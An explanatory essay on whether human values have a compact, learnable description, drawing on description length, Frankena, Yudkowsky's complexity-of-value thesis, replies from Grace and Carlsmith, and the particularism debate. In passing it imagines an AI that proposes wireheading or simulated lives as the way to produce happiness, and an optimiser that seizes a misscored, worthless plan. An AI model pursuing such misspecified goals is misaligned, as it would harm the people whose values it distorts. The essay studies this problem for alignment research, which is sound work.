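# Whether human values have a compact representation that can be learned across cultures and tasks

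## What would a compact, learnable representation of human values be?

Human values are the things that people and groups treat as worth pursuing or protecting, such as health, loyalty, knowledge or independence. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked whether a short description could cover them, and whether an outsider (a child, an anthropologist, a machine) could recover that description from examples. A description is compact if it is much shorter than a list of every case it covers. It is learnable if a learner can recover it from a feasible number of examples, accurately enough to judge new cases. People use the phrase "human values" for different things, so its meaning has to be clear before either term can apply.

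### What people want, what they judge right, and what is good

William Frankena, in his encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation*, observed that a phrase like "American values" usually refers to what Americans desire or think good. Speakers also extend it to what people think is right. Some writers use "values" for things that are good regardless of what anyone thinks.

What a person values, what he judges to be morally right, and what is in fact good can differ. A man who looks after his ailing father may want to be free of the work, judge that leaving would be wrong, and still be mistaken about which course would be better. His want is evidence that he values his freedom. His verdict on leaving is a moral judgement. Which course would in fact be better is a question about goodness, meaning what is worth pursuing, if anything is. Philosophers call the study of goodness axiology, and the Stanford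 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes it as mainly concerned with "classifying what things are good, and how good they are".

Economists describe what people want as preferences, which are rankings of options, usually inferred from choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that such rankings mix values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure. If someone puts a career before relationships, their choices look the same whether they acted from ambition or social pressure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but can mislead. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more narrowly still, as the criteria people choose by when those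 criteria are more than a means to something else.

Choices and questionnaires are evidence of what people value, and verdicts on cases are evidence of their moral judgements, but such data are not enough to establish what is good. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people do or believe cannot settle what they ought to do, because they could be wrong. In a summary for Google DeepMind (2020), he adds that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. Even a perfectly accurate summary of their preferences would record those lowered hopes.

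So a compact account of one of these things need not be a compact account of another. Hedonists have a very short theory of goodness, that only pleasure is good in itself, but they can accept that people want and condemn a disorderly variety of things.

### Description length

The strictest meaning of "short" comes from a theory that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. Write the object as a string of 0s and 1s, and let a description of it be any program that prints the string and stops. The description length is the number of bits in the shortest such program, also known as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. In the notation of Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, for a programming language A and a string x:

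K_A(x) = min { |p| : A(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p, and A(p) is its output. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because "print 0 a million times" describes it completely. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) sets out this counting argument in full.

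Verdicts on a long list of cases form a string too, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable". Nearly all conceivable sets of verdicts are therefore incompressible, so it is a strong claim that the actual human verdicts are compact. Some writers claim instead that human value is incompressible, which is difficult to prove. Bédard proves that no program can compute the description length of every string. He also presents Chaitin's theorem, which says that for any formal system of axioms there is a length L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's description length exceeds L. Someone who finds a short description of human values can produce it as evidence, but someone who fails to find one cannot, in general, prove that none exists.

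Description length also depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much. If U is a universal language, one that can run programs written in any other, then for every language A there is a constant c_A such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + c_A

The constant is the length of a program in U that interprets A, and it doesn't depend on the length of x. The complexities that any two universal languages assign to a string therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, expected the difference between reasonable languages to be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be nearly the same in all of them.

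A difference of a few hundred bits between description languages hardly matters for a Russian novel, but it outweighs everything else for a table of 16 verdicts. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, studied the short strings that people produce when they try to be random. They call the choice of language a fundamental problem at that scale, since every string has minimal complexity in some language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) shows how to construct such a language by adding to an ordinary universal language one very short command that runs the long program for the desired string. The new language is still universal and the invariance theorem still holds, but the theorem's constant now includes the length of that program.

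Natural languages have many short commands that rely on what the reader already knows. "Treat people fairly" is only three words long, but a reader who doesn't know what counts as fair would need a longer description that includes that knowledge. How compact human values look will therefore depend in part on what knowledge the describer can assume.

### Other ways to be compact

People who call values compact often mean something looser than a short program. Many philosophers mean that a few principles would cover them. Frankena's survey of theories of the good includes several with a single item: pleasure for the hedonists, knowledge for Spinoza, power for Nietzsche. Pluralists such as G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross preferred lists, which might include pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship and justice. A list of five goods is short, but its reader must still recognise friendship and decide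 what to do when friendship and justice conflict. Codifiability is a more demanding standard, which a list containing the word "justice" does not meet. Morality is codifiable if someone can state principles that link the non-moral features of acts (who was hurt, who agreed to what) to moral verdicts.

Psychologists more often represent values with a few numbers. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes ten basic values, among them self-direction, achievement, benevolence, security and tradition, and arranges them in a circle according to which ones conflict. Two axes cross the circle, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. A person's position can be roughly described by two numbers, one for each axis. Statistical axes like these compress the variation between people. If everyone cared equally about their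 children's survival, that value would contribute nothing to any axis, even though a description of human values would have to include it.

A biologist might take a compact representation to be something short that produces human values without listing them, such as a genome together with an upbringing. Romano and colleagues give the first forty binary digits of π after the point as an example of a string that looks patternless to people, though a short program can generate any number of the digits. An adult's values could also be sprawling and still come from a process with a short description.

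The length of a description depends on what other information is available. Kolmogorov also defined a conditional description length, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. A genome might be a short description of someone's values given the society around them, but it wouldn't come close to describing those values by itself. The measure also ignores running time, so a description can be short but need twenty years and a whole society to run, which makes it of little use for predicting a judgment someone will make tomorrow.

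### Sixteen cases

A compact representation of values reduces the amount of data a learner needs. A small example shows how, and what can go wrong.

Suppose an observer wants to learn when people in a village find it acceptable for a neighbour to take a ladder from someone's shed. For each incident, the observer records whether the owner agreed, whether the need was urgent, whether the ladder came back, and whether the neighbour is the owner's relative. These four yes/no answers can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways.

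If any pattern of verdicts is possible, the observer needs a table with one bit for each of the 16 situations, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such tables. In section *7.6 Limitations* of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth make the general point that each example fixes one bit of the table and leaves the bits for unseen cases free. After 15 verdicts, two tables remain, which differ only on the sixteenth case, and the observer has no reason to prefer either. To identify the right table, the observer must see all 16 cases, which leaves none to predict.

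Now suppose the observer knows that the verdict always matches one of the four features or its opposite. Eight rules remain, so three bits are enough to specify the right one and three well-chosen cases to find it.

| | Owner agreed | Urgent need | Ladder returned | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Case 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Case 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |

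If the villagers accept all three, they go by the owner's agreement. If they accept the first two and object to the third, they go by urgency. Each of the eight possible patterns of verdicts matches exactly one of the eight rules, so the observer can work out the other 13 verdicts without watching any more cases. The choice of cases matters, though. If the ladder came back exactly when the owner had agreed, the observer could watch eight different situations and still not know whether the villagers cared about the agreement or the ladder's return.

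People seem to have some preference for short rules when they learn. Jacob Feldman found in 2000 that concepts are harder for people to learn when their shortest logical formulas are longer. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) builds on this result to test language models.

The whole saving in the village came from an assumption that can be false. Suppose custom there forbids taking tools while the moon wanes, and nothing else counts. The observer's four questions don't cover the moon. The observer collects three verdicts as before and finds a rule that fits them, because every pattern of three verdicts fits one of the eight rules. After that, the rule is right about half the time, no better than guessing. If the observer keeps watching, two incidents with the same four answers will sooner or later get opposite verdicts, and even the full 16-bit table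 will fail. With the moon on the list, the observer would have had ten rules to choose from and could have identified the right one in four cases.

The villagers' custom is equally simple in both versions of the story, but it is compact only for the observer with the right vocabulary and looks like noise to the other. We can't always say which vocabulary is simpler. Poole and Mackworth recode three yes/no features as three new ones, each a combination of the old. A rule that takes a single letter in one coding needs a complicated formula in the other, and vice versa. A similarity metric (a rule for how alike any two cases are) builds in the same kind of assumption as a list of features. Some researchers hope that the world supplies the features, so that many different learners would form the same concepts, which they call natural abstractions.

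### Across cultures and across tasks

Two more villages might use different rules, one going by whether the owner agreed and the other by urgency. They would disagree about particular ladders, but a single list of eight rules covers them both, and an observer who has the list needs only three cases in each village to learn its rule. The list doesn't include the rule of the village that goes by the moon. When people ask whether one description of values could serve many cultures, they may be asking whether cultures put different weights on the same things, as these two villages do, or whether the things themselves differ.

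Schwartz's theory is of the first kind. The same ten values appear everywhere, and people differ in how they rank them. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes a case that is harder to place, drawn from work with users of an app for exchanging favours. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should ask for more help than they gave. A community that supported older people rejected this because the older people mostly asked for help and did not volunteer. It took fairness to mean an even division of work among the helpers. Both groups might well have rated fairness as very important on a questionnaire.

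Osman and d'Inverno represent values as a branching diagram in which each branch has a number for its importance, and both meanings of fairness fit under one heading. A shared structure like this is always possible, because any two structures can be combined into a larger one in which each culture gives zero weight to the parts it does not use. A shared structure is therefore informative only if it is not much larger than what each culture would need alone.

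The question about tasks is whether the same values predict what a person says in a survey, what they choose when something is at stake and how they judge other people's acts. Schwartz defines values as carrying over from one situation to another, unlike norms and attitudes, which usually concern particular acts or objects. But what a questionnaire measures may not fit that definition. If it does, people who rank benevolence first should also give more of their time to others and judge neglect more harshly. Otherwise, each task may have its own compact description, and a learner that has mastered survey answers would have to learn to predict choices separately.

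### Why the question matters

In ethics, the answer bears on what moral knowledge is. If a few principles in non-moral terms generated the verdicts of competent people, then someone with no moral sense could apply them from a book. If no such principles exist, moral competence looks more like trained perception, and philosophers who search for principles may be looking for the wrong thing. Psychologists face the related question of how children who have heard a limited number of verdicts can judge cases nobody has discussed with them. The 16-case table shows that they cannot do this without some prior restriction on the rules they consider. Experiments are needed to find out what the restriction is and whether children everywhere share it.

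AI developers have a practical interest in this question, because a common way to make a model act on human values is to have people compare pairs of its answers and then train it towards the ones they prefer. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. These figures are approximate, since the readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined its terms.

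The other common approach is to write the values out in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text lacks the structure to make that interpretation reliable in unfamiliar situations. They want representations that include the reasons behind a value, so that it can be applied to new cases, though they concede that such representations are still mostly theoretical. A developer whose model misjudges a new case would want to know whether the model lacks a feature that people's verdicts depend on. A few more examples may correct the model if it already has those features, but if one is missing, more comparisons described in the same terms will not.

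## Are human values too complex to compress?

If human values had a short enough description, a developer could type it into an AI system and would not need to collect comparisons from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Complexity of value* that no developer will manage this. He considers an AI that must act well without any further information from people once it is built. He argues that its goals would need a long description, and that an AI whose goal could be stated in a few lines would do the wrong things.

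The thesis combines three claims. The first, intrinsic complexity, is that what people want consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The second, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce those facts to one elegant principle fail. The third, fragility, is that a description with a small part missing or altered can lose most or all of the value of the complete one.

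To illustrate intrinsic complexity, Yudkowsky imagines someone explaining to an AI what kind of happiness is worth having. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing simulation. The person explains that friendships should be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a human relationship a good one. Each answer contains something the AI could not have worked out from the previous ones. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example that may still help intuition. The example assumes an AI that knows almost nothing about people, and one that had read a few thousand novels might need far fewer corrections.

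### Frankena's list

Yudkowsky cites a list in Frankena's *Ethics* (1973) as evidence that people want many separate things. It includes life and consciousness; health; pleasure, happiness and contentment; knowledge, truth and wisdom; beauty and the experience of it; moral virtue; love, friendship and cooperation; a just distribution of goods and evils; a harmonious life; power and achievement; self-expression and freedom; security and adventure; and a good reputation.

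Yudkowsky presents these as things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. Frankena, however, was collecting the candidates that philosophers consider when they ask what it is rational to desire for its own sake, which is a question about goodness. He was not reporting a survey of any culture. He also noted that the items overlap and that readers could add others, so the length of the list means little.

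Yudkowsky thinks that attempts to shorten the list by reducing one value to another usually fail. He tests the claim that people want freedom only for the happiness it brings by looking for other ways to produce that happiness. An agent that cared only about happiness and had little power might give people some freedom, because that makes them a bit happier. With enormous power, the same agent would have better options, such as manufacturing vast numbers of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. People who recoil from that outcome want something besides happiness.

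This test separates ends from means, but a description of values can be short for other reasons. Neither the desire for sugar nor the desire for fat is a means to satisfying the other, but anyone who knows that early humans were often short of energy-rich food could predict both. Values that do not reduce to one another may still follow a pattern, which is enough to compress them.

A list of names also leaves out the definitions. Yudkowsky doubts that many of the items have simple definitions that separate their valuable forms from their worthless ones, such as a friendship from a convincing imitation. This is a better argument for complexity than the number of items, because one item that is hard to define could need a longer description than ten easy ones.

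### One good or many

Philosophers have long argued over this kind of reduction. Monists hold that only one thing is good in itself, while pluralists hold that several are. The best-known monists are the hedonists, who according to Frankena hold that pleasure alone is good in itself and that its pleasantness is what makes it good. Jeremy Bentham went further and held that only the amount counts, so that "Quantity of pleasure being equal, pushpin is as good as poetry" (pushpin was a children's game). John Stuart Mill disagreed, because he thought mental pleasures could be better than physical ones even when the amount was no greater. Mill's theory therefore needs a ranking of the kinds of pleasure in addition to Bentham's single scale, and that ranking could turn out as long as a pluralist's list.

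Eudoxus, Epicurus and Mill argued that pleasure must be the good because people ultimately desire nothing else. If that premise about what people value, called psychological hedonism, were true, it would reduce Frankena's list to one item, plus the facts about what pleases whom. Aristotle and Joseph Butler replied that people get pleasure from knowledge because they already wanted it for reasons other than pleasure. Frankena finds this reply strong enough to conclude that psychological hedonism is unproven and may be false. He adds that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to fail to get it.

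Henry Sidgwick defended hedonism without relying on what people desire. He went through the proposed goods, asked which were good apart from their consequences, and concluded that only experiences are, and only to the extent that they are pleasant. W. D. Ross used much the same method but reached a pluralist conclusion. His list of goods includes virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the distribution of happiness according to desert, and he ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. Since much the same method led them to opposite answers, it cannot settle the question by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, most philosophers who have written on the question were not hedonists, and *Pleasure and its intrinsic value* (1994) defends the view that most of the traditional candidates are good in themselves.

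Frankena himself would keep every item on the list, provided that the good lies in experiencing it and that the experience brings some kind of satisfaction. This short condition covers the whole list. But he also holds that pleasure, contentment and bliss differ in kind, so no common scale measures them and a purely quantitative calculation of value is impossible. To settle hard choices, a description based on his view would also need instructions for choosing between the kinds, and it is unclear how long those would be.

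### The contrast with factual reasoning

Yudkowsky thinks that factual reasoning, unlike human values, has a simple core. Ideally, it comes down to preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that match the evidence. Early humans evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes were poisonous, yet their descendants worked out how the planets move. Yudkowsky expects an AI trained on varied factual problems to pick up the same core. He does not expect this of an AI trained on varied moral problems. If values have many independent parts, the training problems may never involve the part that the next problem depends on. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of goals.

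The comparison is uneven because it sets a method for learning facts beside the content of human values. The rules for learning facts may be short even though the facts themselves are long, and nobody could derive the course of the Nile from a preference for simple hypotheses. The ethical counterpart of those rules would be a method for finding out what people value. Yudkowsky claims only that there is no simple solution that is not "meta", and an instruction to find out what people value and act on it would be meta. Such an instruction could be short because people would supply the content.

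### The counting argument

Yudkowsky bases his case for incompressibility on the mathematical fact that most strings can't be shortened much. In his example, fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 2⁷⁹ (about 600 billion trillion) can be shortened by even ten bytes (80 bits). He grants that this does not prove that every attempt to reduce human value to a simple principle must fail, but he thinks it gives strong reason to expect failure in advance.

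The calculation is correct for strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Moral codes do not arise that way, and neither do most computer files. Nearly all letters, photographs and accounts belong to the tiny fraction of strings that can be compressed, because the processes that produced them had regularities. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Most complex things are not very compressible*, makes an exception for anything a simple algorithm generated. He also notes that *Romeo and Juliet* compresses far better than random text, though he would be astonished if a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with only 100 internal states could print it.

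Human values are the product of evolution and culture, and it is unclear whether that makes them an exception. Natural selection is easy to describe, but a short program that simulated it would produce many kinds of creatures, and finding the human ones takes more information. Yudkowsky considers a machine of perhaps 100 states that reruns evolutionary history, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it reaches one like ours. He sets this aside because it would use an unrealistic amount of computing power and do terrible things to the species it discarded. The machine would also need a test for recognising a species like ours, which would add to the length of the description.

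A further difficulty is that the figure of 1,000 bytes is ambiguous. If it is the length of the shortest possible description, then by definition nobody can shorten it, and the counting adds nothing. If it is only the shortest description anyone has found, the chance of improving on it depends on how they looked. The argument is still a fair answer to people who have no particular theory but suggest that values might turn out to be simple underneath. They could say the same of any complicated thing, and it cannot be true of most of them. Against someone with a theory, the record of earlier theories is better evidence. Yudkowsky mentions Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that it all comes down to increasing the compression of sensory information, and few people recognise everything they care about in either.

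### Fragility and faces

LessWrong's wiki entry *Complexity of value*, which has the same title as Yudkowsky's, compares values to a phone number. A caller who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone who is 90% like their friend. Yudkowsky similarly claims that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness might create none of the value. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that someone conscious has to live it.

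Fragility and complexity are different properties. A phone number is simple, but one wrong digit makes it useless, while *Romeo and Juliet* is complex and remains readable with many misprints. Fragility also depends on the encoding. One wrong letter in the play spoils a word, but one wrong byte in a compressed file of the play can garble everything after it. A specification compressed into the fewest possible bytes has no redundancy, so it would be fragile in this way whatever it described.

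Carlsmith finds two claims about fragility in Yudkowsky's writing. The first is that certain single losses would ruin the future. Without boredom, people might replay one perfect experience forever; without a concern for reality, they might live in simulations; without consciousness, nobody would be there to enjoy anything. Yudkowsky says explicitly that not every loss would be so serious. The second, much stronger claim is that a slight change to human values in almost any direction would destroy most of the future's value.

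Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that examples of the first kind do little to support the second, because each sets one component to zero. Human faces would also count as fragile by that test, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but models that learn from photographs rarely make such mistakes. Grace found almost no malformed faces on a website of computer-generated portraits. She made the same comparison earlier in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, adding that even a handwritten description of values might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years. She also argues that people learn their values partly from examples and end up somewhat different from one another, so an AI whose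 values fell within the human range might be no worse to have in charge than another person.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a face generator only has to produce typical faces, whereas an AI that pursues a goal scores the possible outcomes and picks the highest. Suppose it scores a million plans whose true worth ranges from 0 to 50 points. Every score is within one point of the plan's true worth, except that one worthless plan gets 100. Anyone who tests the scores on randomly chosen plans will almost certainly find them accurate, but the AI will always pick the worthless plan. Similarly, when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get patterned noise unless they add constraints that keep the image natural.

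Carlsmith describes the general form of this problem, which AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. The name comes from an economist's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Two measures of value may agree closely on familiar options but diverge in the much larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. He doesn't think this proves that value is fragile, because someone would still have to explain when and why the measures diverge.

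The argument also sets no minimum for how much two sets of values must differ, so it should apply to differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repeated bliss, or life in a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's examples their ideal futures would be worthless. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that rival moral systems give the same answer about stealing from the poor because people built them to fit the same everyday cases, but give very different answers in extreme cases. People might come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith treats that as a separate empirical claim, which nobody has yet defended. Still, he expects that plenty of humans with unlimited power would produce a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, some differences in values are harmless even under extreme optimisation.

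Whether an imperfect description of human values is good enough depends on how it is used. A description with small errors could predict people's answers well and guide an adviser, but be dangerous as a goal for a powerful system to maximise. Grace adds that a system with slightly wrong values is less of a threat if people can correct it faster than its influence grows.

### What the genome can hold

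Biology limits how complex the inherited part of human values can be. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* treats values as evolved adaptations, and in the discussion below the essay its author remarks that one description of them fits in a genome of about 4 gigabytes. The human genome is actually smaller, at about 750 megabytes, because it has roughly three billion letters and each of the four possible letters can be stored in two bits.

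This limit is 750,000 times the 1,000 bytes in Yudkowsky's example, so values could be extremely complex and still fit. But it does rule out inheriting a separate verdict for every case. Four yes/no features gave 16 cases in the village with the ladder, but 33 features would give more than eight billion. The genome has only about six billion bits, many of which have nothing to do with values. Whatever people inherit must therefore work by rules that cover many cases.

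The limit presupposes a living cell that can read the genome and a body in which the embryo can grow. It also leaves out everything that happens after birth. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* acknowledges that some adaptations may depend on upbringing, and suggests that people who grow up in a society under threat might give more weight to social cohesion. A genome could contain that rule, but it wouldn't record whether a particular person's childhood was dangerous.

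Human values also depend on culture, which is not encoded in the genome. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and that they have equal status in heaven. This belief helped to end slavery. It also led believers to send out missionaries, which may be part of why it spread. According to the page, such events shaped human values only because of the particular brains they acted on, and another species would have reacted differently at every step.

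Someone who had a person's genome, a full record of their surroundings and a program that simulated human development could in principle compute that person's values. The combined length of these three is therefore an upper limit on the description length of the values. This limit is very loose, because the record would include a great deal that had no effect on the values.

### Learning a long description

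If Yudkowsky is right, no programmer will write an adequate specification of human values in a page of code. Values could still be compact, because a description of 1,000 bytes, or of several million, is far shorter than a list of every case. Yudkowsky concludes that developers will need systems that learn values or work out what people mean.

A longer description takes more evidence to learn. A yes/no verdict gives at most one bit of information, so a learner with no initial preference among the possible 1,000-byte descriptions would need at least 8,000 verdicts to be sure of finding the right one, whereas the observer in the village needed three. That is a small number for a company that trains models on the writing of millions of people. But more examples help only if they rule out some of the remaining descriptions, and Yudkowsky worries that the available data may never separate some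 of these, as when the ladder came back exactly when its owner had agreed to the loan. If 50 of the 1,000 bytes stay undetermined, as many as 2⁴⁰⁰ different descriptions will fit everything the learner has seen.

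## If people can learn moral words, must the words track a pattern?

Yudkowsky assumes that a full specification of what people value exists, even if it takes thousands of bytes. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could write one in non-moral terms, however long. Others reply that there must be a pattern to describe, because children learn words like "cruel" and "kind" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. This dispute about moral judgements also matters for values, since people who value kindness care about whatever the word applies to.

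### Why an outsider might be unable to go on

Most moral philosophers accept that moral facts depend on non-moral ones, a relation they call supervenience. If two acts are exactly alike in who did what, why, and with what results, one cannot be wrong and the other permissible. John McDowell argued in 1981 that supervenience doesn't guarantee that a non-moral description could replace the moral words. Someone could describe every act on a long list of cruel acts in non-moral terms, and the descriptions might share nothing that would help a reader identify another cruel act. The reader might already need to understand the word "cruel" to see why those acts belong together.

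Simon Blackburn gave the name shapelessness to the thesis that the things a moral word applies to share no real similarity that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Pekka Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects the examples that philosophers use to support it. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty include kicking a dog, teasing a thin-skinned person and forgetting to send someone a party invitation. She contrasts them with a spinal tap, which hurts but is not cruel. Simon Kirchin describes an adult who won't share chocolate with a young child, which might be cruel but can be kind if the child's teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all. Kirchin thinks such complications can continue indefinitely, so an outsider who had studied these cases would still not know whether refusing the next child was cruel.

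McDowell claimed only that there may be no such similarity. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that there is none. He also distinguishes the claim that the meaning of "cruel" does not contain a non-moral definition from the stronger claim that no amount of investigation would find one. People understood the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered what all water has in common, and cruelty could turn out the same way. Examples like Little's show at most that knowing what the word means isn't enough to identify the common feature.

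### Principles and their exceptions

Particularists, the best known of whom is Jonathan Dancy, go further and hold that ethics cannot be codified. They point out that principles have exceptions and the exceptions have exceptions. Their opponents Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Some principles hold without exception, but only because they are true by definition. As *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* points out, a particularist can agree that murder is always wrong if "murder" just means wrongful killing.

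Dancy also thinks that the same consideration can count for an act in one situation and against it in another, a view he calls holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Dancy describes a virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters. His former colleague David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance".

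A subject can be sensitive to context and still be codified. Richard Holton makes this point with a compost heap in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002). Alkaline material is good for a heap that is too acidic and bad for one that is already alkaline, but a gardener can write down principles that mention both the material and the heap. For ethics to resist codification, there must also be infinitely many considerations that could matter. Holton therefore takes the particularist to claim that no finite set of finite principles, combined with a full non-moral description of any act, yields all the true verdicts and no false ones. He has to specify "finite" because supervenience guarantees an infinite list with one entry for every possible act. He adds that the particularist's worry would remain even if the possible acts were finite in number but too many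 to survey. The particularist would then be denying that ethics can be given a compact non-moral description.

A handful of examples cannot establish this. The status of the promise in the story changed twice, but the principle that people should keep a promise unless breaking it saves more lives than it takes would account for both changes. Particularists expect one exception after another to that principle. They may be right, but nobody has shown that the exceptions never run out.

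### The argument from finite learners

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that if the particularists were right, nobody could learn to use moral words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out their argument in steps. If the non-moral facts fix the moral ones, then for each complete non-moral description N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on that makes an act right, it is true that any act fitting that description is right. These truths combine into a single long one:

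If an act fits N₁ or N₂ or N₃ or …, then it is right.

A particularist can accept this as long as the descriptions on the list share no pattern. But people are finite and can meet only a few of the descriptions, yet they learn the word and apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the descriptions must have something in common that learners have picked up. The village with the ladder shows why this is plausible. If any table of 16 verdicts is possible, then knowing 15 of the verdicts gives no information about the last.

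The common element need not be a single feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that tennis, chess and other games seem to share no single property, only overlapping resemblances. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) illustrates this with four games. The first two share a feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. No feature belongs to all four, but each has F₁, F₂ or F₃, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith count as a pattern.

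Critics object that this makes patterns too easy to find, since the four games also share the property of being game one, two, three or four. Tsu replies on behalf of Jackson, Pettit and Smith that a disjunction of features is more informative than a list of the games. A learner can check whether a fifth activity has one of the three features, but the list of four games doesn't help classify it.

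### Competence without a common feature

Tsu does not think the argument works, and collects four replies to it. Jay Garfield uses the argument's own reasoning against it. Finite people couldn't learn an enormously complex pattern either, so the pattern would have to be short and clear. Such a pattern ought to be easy to find, he says, but hardly anyone has produced a convincing formula even for "game". The lack of a formula is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often follow rules they can't state. Native speakers can immediately tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing how to state the rule it breaks. But Garfield is right that learning limits how complex the pattern can be. Whatever children pick up has to be simple enough to learn from the examples they meet in childhood, given whatever they bring to the task.

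Dancy replies in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn a concept from examples that lack the kind of similarity his opponents require. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found in the 1970s that people recognize robins as birds more quickly than they recognize penguins as birds. She proposed that people learn the features of typical birds, such as flying and having feathers, and count other creatures as birds if they have enough of those features. All birds do descend from a single ancestral group, but people can learn the word without knowing that. It is less clear that "right" works like "bird", and the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats this as the weak point in Dancy's reply.

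Even if "right" works this way, a prototype is also a pattern. Suppose something counts as a bird if it has at least three of five typical features. Of the 32 possible combinations of features, 16 qualify. No feature is present in all 16, but the rule takes one line to state. Dancy's reply therefore shows that the concept doesn't need a common feature, but not that it lacks a short description. If someone could list the typical features of right acts in non-moral terms and say how many were enough, the result would be a codification of rightness, which Dancy rejects.

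John Horty explains competence in terms of default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot adopt this account, because a feature with exceptions is not common to all the cases. Mark Lance and Margaret Little apply a similar idea to ethics. They say lying is wrong in normal conditions, which do not hold when a murderer at the door asks where the victim is, or when everyone is playing a game in which deception is part of the fun.

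Default rules save space only if the exceptions have some order, because the learner also needs to know when each default fails. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge use this to argue that there must be principles after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that a person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered, and a finite number of conditions strengthened or cancelled them in regular ways. Mark Schroeder objects that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliable people are. Even wise people may go wrong in very unfamiliar circumstances, and the pattern they have learned might cover only the kinds of situations they are used to.

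### A pattern in the people who judge

McDowell, in the last of the four replies, suggests that what unites the acts may lie in the people who respond to them. Speakers understand one another, he says, because they share what Stanley Cavell called "routes of interest and feeling". Tsu's example is an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances in front of his even older parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone would call them pious.

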